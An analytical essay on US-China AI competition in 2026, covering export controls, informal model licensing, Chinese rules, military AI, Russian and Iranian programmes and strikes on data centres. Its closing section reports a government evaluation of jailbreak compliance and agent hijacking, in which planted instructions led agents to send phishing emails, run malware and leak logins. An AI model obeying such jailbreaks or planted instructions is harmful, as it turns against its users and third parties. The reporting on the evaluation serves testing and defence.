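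Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more. Chan thinks American export controls drove much of this change, which supports the complaint that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. But market share is a poor measure of progress when both governments restrict the competing chips, and Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's.

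### What Washington can make a developer do

The Trump administration came to office opposed to regulating AI. By the summer of 2026, it was deciding when individual models could come out. The change took about two months:

- **2 June:** Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before release.
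- **12 June:** The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw them.
- **26 June:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day.
- **1 July:** Anthropic's models returned, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).
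- **8 July:** Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.
- **Early August:** The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order allows developers to give the government early access but doesn't require it. Trump also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security argued that he couldn't have created such a requirement without Congress or an existing statute, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department achieved much the same result as a mandatory requirement by treating a model as an export.

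The Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's model Fable 5 remotely. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using the model, but in practice Americans lost access too. A month before the measure, Anthropic had complained that export law didn't stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely.

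Critics from different political camps said the result amounted to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that the order in practice created an involuntary approval system, citing the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Lee had been unsure whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but concluded from its treatment of OpenAI that it was not, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that strongly opposes Trump, makes the same case from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), but concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos and that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model.

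Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The dispute is therefore mostly about procedure. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the most favourable account of the June order. It argues that any workable mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous abilities, and that such a test is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order.

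Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, for the same reason that CAISI uses private tests, but that doesn't explain why the administration also kept the framework secret. The public could safely know who gets early access, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to disclose these details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

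In these events, the United States also gave up little of its lead under government pressure. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance. Together, that is about a month, and by nearly every estimate the United States could lose a month and still be ahead. In June the government used its power to delay AI for the sake of safety, but it gained very little time.

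### What Beijing can make a developer do

China has no comprehensive AI law, although the government began working on one in 2023, and it regulates through narrower rules instead. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. They also require content to reflect "core socialist values", which is why Chinese chatbots avoid many political subjects. China had this form of pre-release approval, designed largely to control speech, three years before the United States improvised its own.

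Another set of Chinese rules, on software vulnerabilities, bears on Anthropic's warning about the Chinese state getting first use of a model like Mythos. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, grants in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the warning has some merit, because the rules might require a lab to tell the government about flaws its model finds. But he cites a study that found the rules unclear about who must report and how serious a flaw has to be, and that raised doubts about whether the ministry in charge could handle all the reports. Since June, the American government has also asked for early access, which makes it harder to treat the practice as peculiar to China.

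In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The Chinese draft is narrower in this respect than the American action in June, which cut off online use. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the ministry issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

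These texts understate the Party's power because it also has informal ways to direct companies. However, a law of April 2025 promised private businesses stronger protection of their rights. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke read it as a sign that the state was relaxing its control, though they warned that it was too early to judge the results.

### Armies and police

The American and Chinese militaries both use commercial AI models. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has bought Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Chinese strategists call their programme "intelligentization" and hope it will help them catch up with and then overtake the US military. Segal writes that the US military used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran.

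Ding disputes Anthropic's claim that new capabilities can reach the battlefield within weeks. He found that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in today's drones. This history is a good guide to technologies that need new vehicles, supply chains and training, but less so to hacking, where a better model can be useful as soon as it runs. So Anthropic's claim is more plausible for cyberattacks than for most other kinds of war.

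Ding also doubts that China would put AI to military use faster than the United States if both had equally good AI. In research due to appear in *Security Studies*, he found that China is well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the armed forces. That contradicts a common American fear about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of moving commercial technology into the PLA. Segal, for example, believes this policy has sped up the flow of AI to the PLA, which could be true even if China remains behind the United States.

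The two states differ much more in policing. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications to control ethnic minorities. Anthropic describes this as repression on a scale that people alone could not achieve, and expects better AI to make it cheaper and more pervasive. The company has a commercial interest in describing China as a threat, but even Ding, who compares its paper to religious dogma, says people should worry about AI surveillance. He objects to the inference that repression would become entrenched around the world if China kept pace in AI. China's sales of surveillance technology help autocrats who want it, but Ding doubts that they turn other governments into autocracies.

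### When a company says no

In late 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began a dispute over the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named the company a supply chain risk. Segal calls this an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms, and notes that American forces were still using Claude at the time. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

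Anthropic could refuse in public, fight the government in court and continue to sell its models. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the PLA. But the refusal was expensive, and it didn't keep AI out of classified military work, because a competitor was available. Having many American labs makes it harder for any one of them to block a use it considers wrong, and also makes it harder to slow AI development.

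Congress has done less. By August, several senators had written to ask about the secret framework, and members had introduced two bills on frontier models, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Most of what the public knows came from journalists and the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users that the limited launch of GPT-5.6 was "bad news" and that the government had asked for it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Americans could read all this within days. That is a check on power, though a slow one if nobody has the votes or legal grounds to act.

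### What allies supply and what they decide

The American lead in computing power depends on companies in other democracies. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and Samsung in South Korea is a major supplier of memory. Japanese firms provide other essential equipment and materials. If the Dutch sold China extreme ultraviolet machines, much of the American policy would fail.

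So these countries could demand a lot in return for their cooperation, but they have usually followed Washington's lead. Trump's first administration blocked Huawei from using TSMC and kept ASML's best machines out of China. The Biden administration later wrote a rule that limited access to American AI technology for countries around the world. When Commerce barred foreigners from Fable 5, it did not exempt allied customers. Trump's June order put American agencies in charge of deciding which models count as dangerous, with no stated role for any ally.

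The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states all want to control some part of AI themselves, partly to depend less on Washington and Beijing. Segal doubts they can do so if the best models keep needing enormous amounts of money and power, but also warns that foreign partners will trust American technology less if Washington politicises its relations with AI firms. Other democracies supply much of the hardware but so far have little say over how anyone uses the models, although advocates of a US lead often speak of a lead for "democracies".

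### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The best evidence that it is comes from Alibaba. In September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech in Hangzhou on the path to artificial superintelligence, and Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) provides a translation. Wu described three stages. In the first, AI learns from people. In the second, which he said was the current stage, it uses tools to act on their behalf. In the third, it learns directly from the physical world, builds its own training systems and redesigns its own architecture. After that, he said, progress would become faster than anyone can imagine. This is very close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line.

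The Chinese technology writer afraw, in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. NBC News reported in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that some Americans had noticed, because it challenged the view that China cares only about practical uses.

Wu was also selling cloud computing. He predicted that the world would end up with five or six giant AI clouds, presented Alibaba as a company that could run one, and compared its free models to Android. He never described superintelligence as a contest with the United States. The speech shows that a large Chinese company takes superintelligence seriously and wants to build it, but not that the Chinese government does.

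Anthropic bases its reading on broader facts. China has the only other labs trying to reach the frontier, the Party badly wants to lead in AI, and the state has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. All of this is true, but a country that wanted better factories and a stronger army, with no particular interest in superintelligence, would do the same things. American Affairs notes that Beijing indisputably wants to lead but measures success differently.

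Chan says China is racing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Chinese labs have worked hard on models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and on storing numbers less precisely so that models run on cheaper hardware. Developers download Chinese models from the Hugging Face website more often than American ones. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

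Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that there is no single finish line and that each country could lead in different parts of AI, which he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity. In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including ones to bring AI into national security agencies and the economy.

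China may not be winning the race for adoption either. Ding points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has excellent cloud companies. Chan and Ding are partly measuring different things, because free models can spread quickly among programmers abroad while ordinary firms in China are slow to reorganise their work. If Ding is right, Anthropic's second scenario, in which China makes up for slightly worse models by adopting them faster, is less likely than the paper suggests.

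Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest case against the idea of a race. His *The most dangerous fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Loke argue that most of China's influential advisers doubt AGI is close, that the leadership has never made it a national target, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They think the real race is among American companies, which cite China when they ask for more energy and less regulation. Rendall and colleagues are more guarded, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

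Companies that profit from a threat have a reason to exaggerate it, but the threat may still be real. Most of the evidence about Beijing's plans also comes from its public statements and what outsiders can see, and a secret project would change little of that until it became very large. Still, a government racing to monopolise superintelligence would probably try to stop its best labs from giving their models away. Yet Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If Beijing uses its new export controls to make more labs close their best models, that would be a reason to reconsider whether it is in such a race.

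It is unclear whether China is staying out of the race by choice or because it lacks the means to compete. Chan attributes its priorities to both policy and a shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage is the main reason, American controls are keeping China out of the race, and relaxing them could bring it in. If Beijing has other goals, the controls matter less for this purpose, and American talk of a race could persuade Chinese leaders that they need to join it. Rendall and colleagues fear this second outcome. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles spurred an American buildup.

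By the same standard, the US government isn't clearly racing to superintelligence either. A congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, but the government never started one, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second most powerful chip, the H200. Superintelligence could still be built without a government project in either country. American labs are trying to build it, at least one large Chinese company says it wants to, and both governments are helping to supply the chips and electricity.

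### How the debate looks in Chinese state media

Chinese state media treat American proposals to slow AI development as part of the same race. In September 2026, the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, interviewed several Chinese experts about Amodei's call for a slower pace. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American officials who reject a moratorium and companies that want a slower pace share the aim of stopping China from catching up. He predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the warnings about runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments have not paid off.

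The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the American lead and the chip controls. But Ma's theory would explain any American policy equally well, because both racing and slowing down count as containment. Ma's prediction also looks wrong, since Anthropic has since delayed training its next model.

Articles like this are poor evidence of what Xi or his advisers privately think, but they do show how a Chinese reader is likely to interpret an American company's proposal for both restraint and new restrictions on China. Such a proposal may lengthen the lead, which increases safety in the racing models, but also raise enmity, which reduces it.

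### Would an accountable leader be safer?

Anthropic argues that the political system in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that elected governments should therefore be responsible for those rules. It reasons that voters, courts and a free press can correct a government that uses AI badly. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government has used AI to monitor Uyghurs without these checks on its power.

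A model's makers don't always control how it behaves later. The American search company Perplexity offered its users a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the Chinese censorship, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Ding concludes that there is no purely American or Chinese AI. His point applies best to open-weight models, because a government has more lasting control over closed ones, as Anthropic's foreign customers found out in June.

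Accountability also protects some people and interests better than others. American voters can punish a president who spies on them, but a Kenyan or a German who loses access to an American model can't. Voters can only punish what they know about, so accountability corrects visible abuse better than it prevents an accident inside a company. Segal notes that the leading labs understand their technology better than the officials who would regulate it. An election two years later would not help if an AI system escaped control on the first serious failure.

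Anthropic warns that AI could free autocrats from needing people to carry out repression, and the most serious objection is that it could do the same for elected leaders. A president who ordered something illegal would need soldiers, police and officials to obey, and some would refuse. AI that could do their work would weaken that protection in the United States as well as in China. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, which would bring about the permanent tyranny that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to prevent by racing ahead.

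The events of 2026 make this less hypothetical. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, under an unpublished framework, lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor he has invested in. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but without published rules it would be difficult to find out.

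Power could also concentrate in the companies. OpenAI researchers wrote in February that private spending on advanced AI may already exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. Segal thinks that a lab with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, sway politics or invent weapons to seize power, and that even today's companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, only a few such companies are at the frontier.

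Advocates of a US lead can reply that the United States should be judged against China. An American president faces elections, judges, rival companies and a hostile press, while Xi faces no comparable checks. Abuses of power in the United States are a reason to strengthen those checks, which losing the lead to China would not do. Several labs and a government that distrust one another are also safer than a single authority over all of them.

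If either the American or the Chinese government had to have a decisive strategic advantage over the world, the American one would be the better bet for most people. But the reply assumes that one of them must, and the evidence on China's aims makes that doubtful. The reply also attributes the safety of American power to checks on the government, which a lead doesn't create and may weaken. Officials have cited the race as a reason for less regulation, and they have used the dangers of the most advanced models to justify a secret process.

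Congress could fix much of this without giving up any of the US lead. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress. Under rules like these, the government could have withdrawn Fable in June just as quickly but would have had to explain why.

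## Russia and Iran: AI programmes behind the frontier

Russia and Iran are far enough behind the United States in AI to be a good test of what a lead does by itself. Both were at war in 2026, Russia with Ukraine and Iran with the United States, and those wars give some evidence of what a country can do with AI that is well short of the best.

### Russian models and their Chinese foundations

Sber, Russia's largest bank, makes the country's best-known model, GigaChat. It unveiled GigaChat 4 in Moscow in late November 2026, at a conference where Vladimir Putin said he would extend the national AI strategy to 2036. Chugueva (2026), in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, wrote that the model can take in a million tokens at once, or at least 2,000 pages of text. Google offered a model with the same capacity in 2024.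 At the same event, an AI agent acting for a Russian fertiliser company bought 100 tons of reagent from an agent acting for an Indian one, but a demonstration at Sber's own conference is weak evidence of the model's quality.

Professors at Skoltech, a Russian university, tested an earlier version of GigaChat on 500 new computer science questions they had written, and it answered 76.9% correctly, according to the university's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026). The examiners gave it a 4, or "good", on a master's-level exam. This result can't be converted into a lag in months without an American model's score on the same questions. However, bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reported that journalists at Novaya Gazeta Europe found GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks.

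They also found that four of five leading Russian models were built on Alibaba's Qwen. The exception was GigaChat, and even its developers said that China's DeepSeek V3 had inspired it. Yandex, the Russian search company, started with Qwen's parameters instead of training from scratch with random ones, and says in its documentation that this cuts a full training cycle to about a tenth of the time.

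Yandex's model is limited by the age of its foundation, Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 was behind the best American models when Alibaba published it in April 2025, and by July 2026 it was 15 months old.

A law that Russia's parliament passed in July allows for this dependence. It calls a model "sovereign" if a Russian company controls every stage of its development and keeps the data in Russia. A "national" model may include foreign components if they are open source. Sergey Boyarsky, who presented the bill, told parliament that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race. Russia's AI strategy is more modest and aims to use foreign models in Russian industry, government and defence. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the strategy names the United States and China as the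 leaders and doesn't present Russia as a competitor in frontier research.

Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, said on 2 December that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). He wanted the state to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly.

### Chips, money and people

The table compares the resources of Russia and Iran with those of American companies. The Russian and American figures come from bne IntelliNews, and the Iranian figure comes from its earlier article, *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap*.

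| | Russia | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.5–2.5 billion for AI hardware, all companies | $115.6 million for AI research, 2025 | $635–665 billion in planned investment, four companies, 2026 |
| Data centres | 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, whole country | No reliable public figure | 1.3 gigawatts, xAI's campus near Memphis |

The four American companies are therefore spending at least 250 times as much as all Russian companies combined, although the American figure covers more than AI hardware. Russia's strategy calls for corporate investment in AI to reach about $11 billion a year by 2030, which is less than 2% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

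Russia's strategy also calls for computing capacity to rise from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, does about a thousandth of that at the precision commonly used for training, so the target equals roughly 1,000 H100s. If the planners meant the higher precision used in scientific computing, the target is closer to 15,000 H100s. The largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of such chips.

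Sanctions explain much of Russia's lag. A Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data, republished in To Vima, found that Russia's annual imports of chips essential for AI had fallen 84% from their pre-war level. Novaya Gazeta Europe counted thousands of AI servers smuggled into Russia in 2024 but only dozens in 2026. AI chips from the Russian company Baikal should arrive around 2029 or 2030, and they already lag behind Nvidia's latest products. German Gref, Sber's chief executive, hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but he must compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026). Electricity is another obstacle, because utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres.

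Russia has also lost many of the people who could have built its AI. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. The economist Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and courts as well as sanctions and the war. Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign competitors out, but members of the elite then seized the successful companies and many founders gave up. Kiselev's argument helps explain why skilled people leave Russia and Iran. Kiselev also concludes that countries ruled by a small circle are destined for technological stagnation, but China is a counterexample, since one party rules it and its labs are only months behind the frontier.

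Russia wants its universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022. The increase will help only if the graduates stay in Russia and have chips to work with.

### Iran's announcements

Most public information about Iran's AI programme comes from officials announcing plans. When the government launched its National AI Organization in July 2024, it gave the budget as around $5 billion, according to Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization*. In early 2025 the government allocated $115.6 million, about 2% of that figure, including $100 million in loans. Iran's stated goal is to be among the world's top ten countries in AI by 2032. Parliament approved the organisation only in late 2025, according to Davidi, a blogger for The Times of Israel.

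In March 2025 Iranian officials unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology. They said it was open source and could run on domestic infrastructure, so that it would work under sanctions or when the internet was down. Iran International, an opposition outlet based in London, reported that Vice-President Hossein Afshin had promised a public test version and then a final one in March 2026. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reported that he had also promised a national cluster of AI chips by late September 2025, but had warned of a slight delay.

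The final version was due in the month that American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Tehran. It is hard to establish from public sources whether it appeared, or how well the platform or the cluster works. The platform is open-source, so its developers may have adapted someone else's model rather than built an Iranian one.

Iran's military claims are equally hard to check. An Iranian interviewee told The National (2025) that AI now handles precise targeting, course corrections in flight and the coordination of drone swarms. Modest models could plausibly do these things, but Iran also has a reason to exaggerate, because such claims might deter an attack. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, by the American security company Recorded Future, finds that sanctions and isolation severely limited Iran's national strategy. It says that Tehran prioritised hacking,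 propaganda, intelligence, weapons and control at home, none of which requires a frontier model.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The evidence on Russian drones is better, because Ukrainian engineers can examine downed aircraft. In a type called the V2U, they found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects and make decisions, but no parts that would let an operator control the drone. On the battlefield, V2Us have flown through jamming, picked targets and coordinated in groups by recognising markings on each other. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and that it kept doing so despite civilian casualties.

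On 6 July 2026 a drone with no link to its operator chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says this may be the first Russian attack that relied entirely on decisions by an onboard AI, though an earlier one is likely, given CSIS's account of the V2U. Russia achieved this with a small model on a cheap computer, and by accepting a risk of killing the wrong people that a more careful army might not have taken.

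Some of this work started outside the Russian government. Volunteers and civilian engineers try out designs in workshops, soldiers use them, and the state then pays to mass-produce those that work. The company Kronshtadt instead advertised large drones with increasingly autonomous software, but CSIS found a wide gap between its claims and what it could deliver.

These drones also depend on American hardware. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems. American companies designed or sold more than half of them, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese companies accounted for less than 9%. The recovered parts are not a random sample, and a company's headquarters doesn't show where its chips were made or who sold them to Russia. Most of the parts are ordinary commercial electronics, which are much harder to keep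 out of Russia than servers full of Nvidia's best chips.

Recorded Future (2026) warns that Russia could pass on technology and tactics from its AI drones to Iran. Iran supplied Russia with attack drones early in the Ukraine war, so the two countries already trade in drones.

### Surveillance, propaganda and hacking

Both governments also use AI to control their own people. Iranian officials presented their national AI platform amid accusations that the state was using facial recognition for surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*. Recorded Future's survey of Iran's domestic security technology includes FindFace, a facial recognition program from the Russian company NtechLab. Iran therefore doesn't need an American or Chinese supplier, or a frontier lab, for facial recognition.

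The AI commission that Putin created in February 2026 includes the head of the FSB, Russia's main security service, as well as the defence minister and representatives of companies such as Yandex. The draft AI law gave the security services a role in certifying "trusted" models but exempted defence and security uses from its rules.

Foreign models matter more than domestic ones for propaganda and hacking. An analysis on the website KCSI argues that Russia uses other countries' language models for disinformation, fake video and automated hacking because it can't train frontier models under sanctions. Recorded Future, which sells protection against such threats, thinks AI makes Iran's attacks easier to multiply and harder to trace. Neither shows how many people believed the propaganda or how many more break-ins succeeded because of AI.

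American AI companies publish reports on Russian and Iranian accounts they have closed, but these cover only what each company catches on its own service. A group that downloads an open-weight model such as Qwen and runs it on its own machines will not appear in them. If companies get better at catching hackers and the hackers switch to such models, the number of reported cases could fall while the problem grows.

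Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so Russian or Iranian hackers can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of waiting for GigaChat or Iran's platform to improve. If they can find the hardware to run it, the AI they use for hacking will be only as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model is.

### AI in the American war with Iran

The US use of AI in the war shows what a country can do with frontier models, though few details are public. Besides Claude, US forces used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. In June, the Russian state outlet RT reported on a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief in an article titled *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*.

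"Helped" could mean anything from summarising reports to selecting targets. The declaration was also part of the Trump administration's effort to intervene in a lawsuit seeking to restrict xAI's data centres in Memphis, so the Pentagon had reason to stress how much it needed them. The declaration is good evidence that American forces used Grok, but not of how much difference Grok made.

Iran could not match this, but it could attack American data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, knocking out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region, and another strike damaged a third data centre in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reported in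 Fortune that banking and payments in the region suffered outages.

In September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones after Iran's strikes, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. The military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but it hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

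*Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published by Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, blames Washington for pressing Gulf states to host data centres as a test of loyalty and then using them for its armed forces. That doesn't justify attacking a site that also serves banks and hospitals. But the Pentagon's declaration, in which RT reports that it compares xAI's data centres to munitions plants, strengthens the point that military use puts data centres at risk.

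Iran still thinks it is useful to threaten data centres. On 30 November, Iranian security chief Mohsen Rezaei said that Iran could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked AI data centres if Trump ordered new strikes. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying that the heart of the US economy was now "right under our feet". The March attacks did nothing on that scale. Most of Amazon's customers moved their work to other regions, and Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026. There is no sign that the strikes delayed an American frontier model. An attack on a much larger AI campus could do more harm, especially while computing power is scarce, but most American capacity is in the United States, beyond the range of Iranian drones.

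### Why the same attack hurt Russia more

In October, soon after Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, Ukraine struck data centres belonging to Yandex, Sber and the social network VKontakte. Neither country has a frontier AI developer. The Russian sites held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). If the figures for national capacity are right, that is 130 to 190 megawatts, or at most about a seventh of the Memphis campus's capacity.

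Russia's AI hardware is also concentrated in a few places. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that the first site hit, in Sasovo, was said to house two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI. The attack started a fire and shut the site down, but the condition of the supercomputers isn't publicly known.

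Yandex has restored most services and 97% of the affected cloud data, but repairs could take up to six months, and some experts expect longer delays. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a group campaigning for internet freedom, as saying that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Russia was already far behind, but losing chips now hurts it more than it would hurt an American company, because Yandex can't simply order replacements as Amazon can and has to buy smuggled chips or wait in line behind Alibaba.

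A country without frontier models can damage one that has them, and can do even more damage to another country without them. Drones and missiles were enough to do this in both wars. The war with Iran also used up American Patriot interceptors, which left Ukraine short of them as Russia stepped up its attacks on the power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues put physical attacks on data centres near the top of their escalation ladder against a superintelligence project, but in 2026 countries carried out such attacks for ordinary military and economic reasons.

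### What a lead over China would change

Russia and Iran are competing to use whatever AI is available, which is different from racing to build frontier models. An American lead over China affects them mainly by changing what China can supply them.

Chinese help would probably matter most for chips. Russia is short of them partly because Chinese companies need all that China can make. If the United States let China buy more Nvidia chips, or if Huawei greatly increased its output, China might have chips to spare for Russia and Iran. Tight controls on China therefore help to keep its partners weak too, as long as China doesn't decide to give them chips that its own companies need.

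The effect on models would be smaller. If Chinese labs fell 12 months behind American ones and kept publishing their weights, Russian developers and hackers would be working from older models, and defenders would have more time to fix the weaknesses that the best models find. But Western companies would also have to stop publishing strong models, because Russian developers build on Llama and Mistral too. If China closed its models, that could set Yandex back further than a few more months of American progress would.

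The US lead in AI makes almost no difference to weapons that already work. A V2U needs only a small model and commercial chips, and FindFace doesn't need a large language model such as GPT-6 or Kimi. Better air defences, stricter checks on who buys components, and data centres farther from hostile countries would do more against these threats.

The United States had a vast lead over Iran in AI and in nearly everything else, but this did not deter Iran from striking Amazon's data centres or from threatening more attacks nine months later. A war already under way is a poor test of leverage, and the lead may have helped American forces in ways that remain secret. But a lead should help most against an opponent like Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and no frontier AI. If such a large lead could not protect the data centres that it depends on, a 12-month lead over China won't protect them by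 itself, since China can reach far more of them.

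## Whether American leadership has meant safer AI: model tests and developers' conduct

American labs usually reach new capabilities first. If they also guard their models better than Chinese labs do, each new dangerous capability appears first in a relatively safe model, and everyone has a few months to prepare before a less guarded model has it too. A US lead would then make the world safer even if no American lab ever used it to slow down.

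### 94% against 8%

Anthropic supports this view with a comparison that CAISI published in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It gave them overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, while the American models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

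CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. But even with only 30 requests, the result would be about 28 answers against 2, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The more serious limitations are that a different jailbreak might have worked better on the American models, and that an answer can be useless to a criminal. CAISI's 2026 tests address both by trying 30 public jailbreaks on each model, using the most effective one, and measuring how much relevant detail the answers contain.

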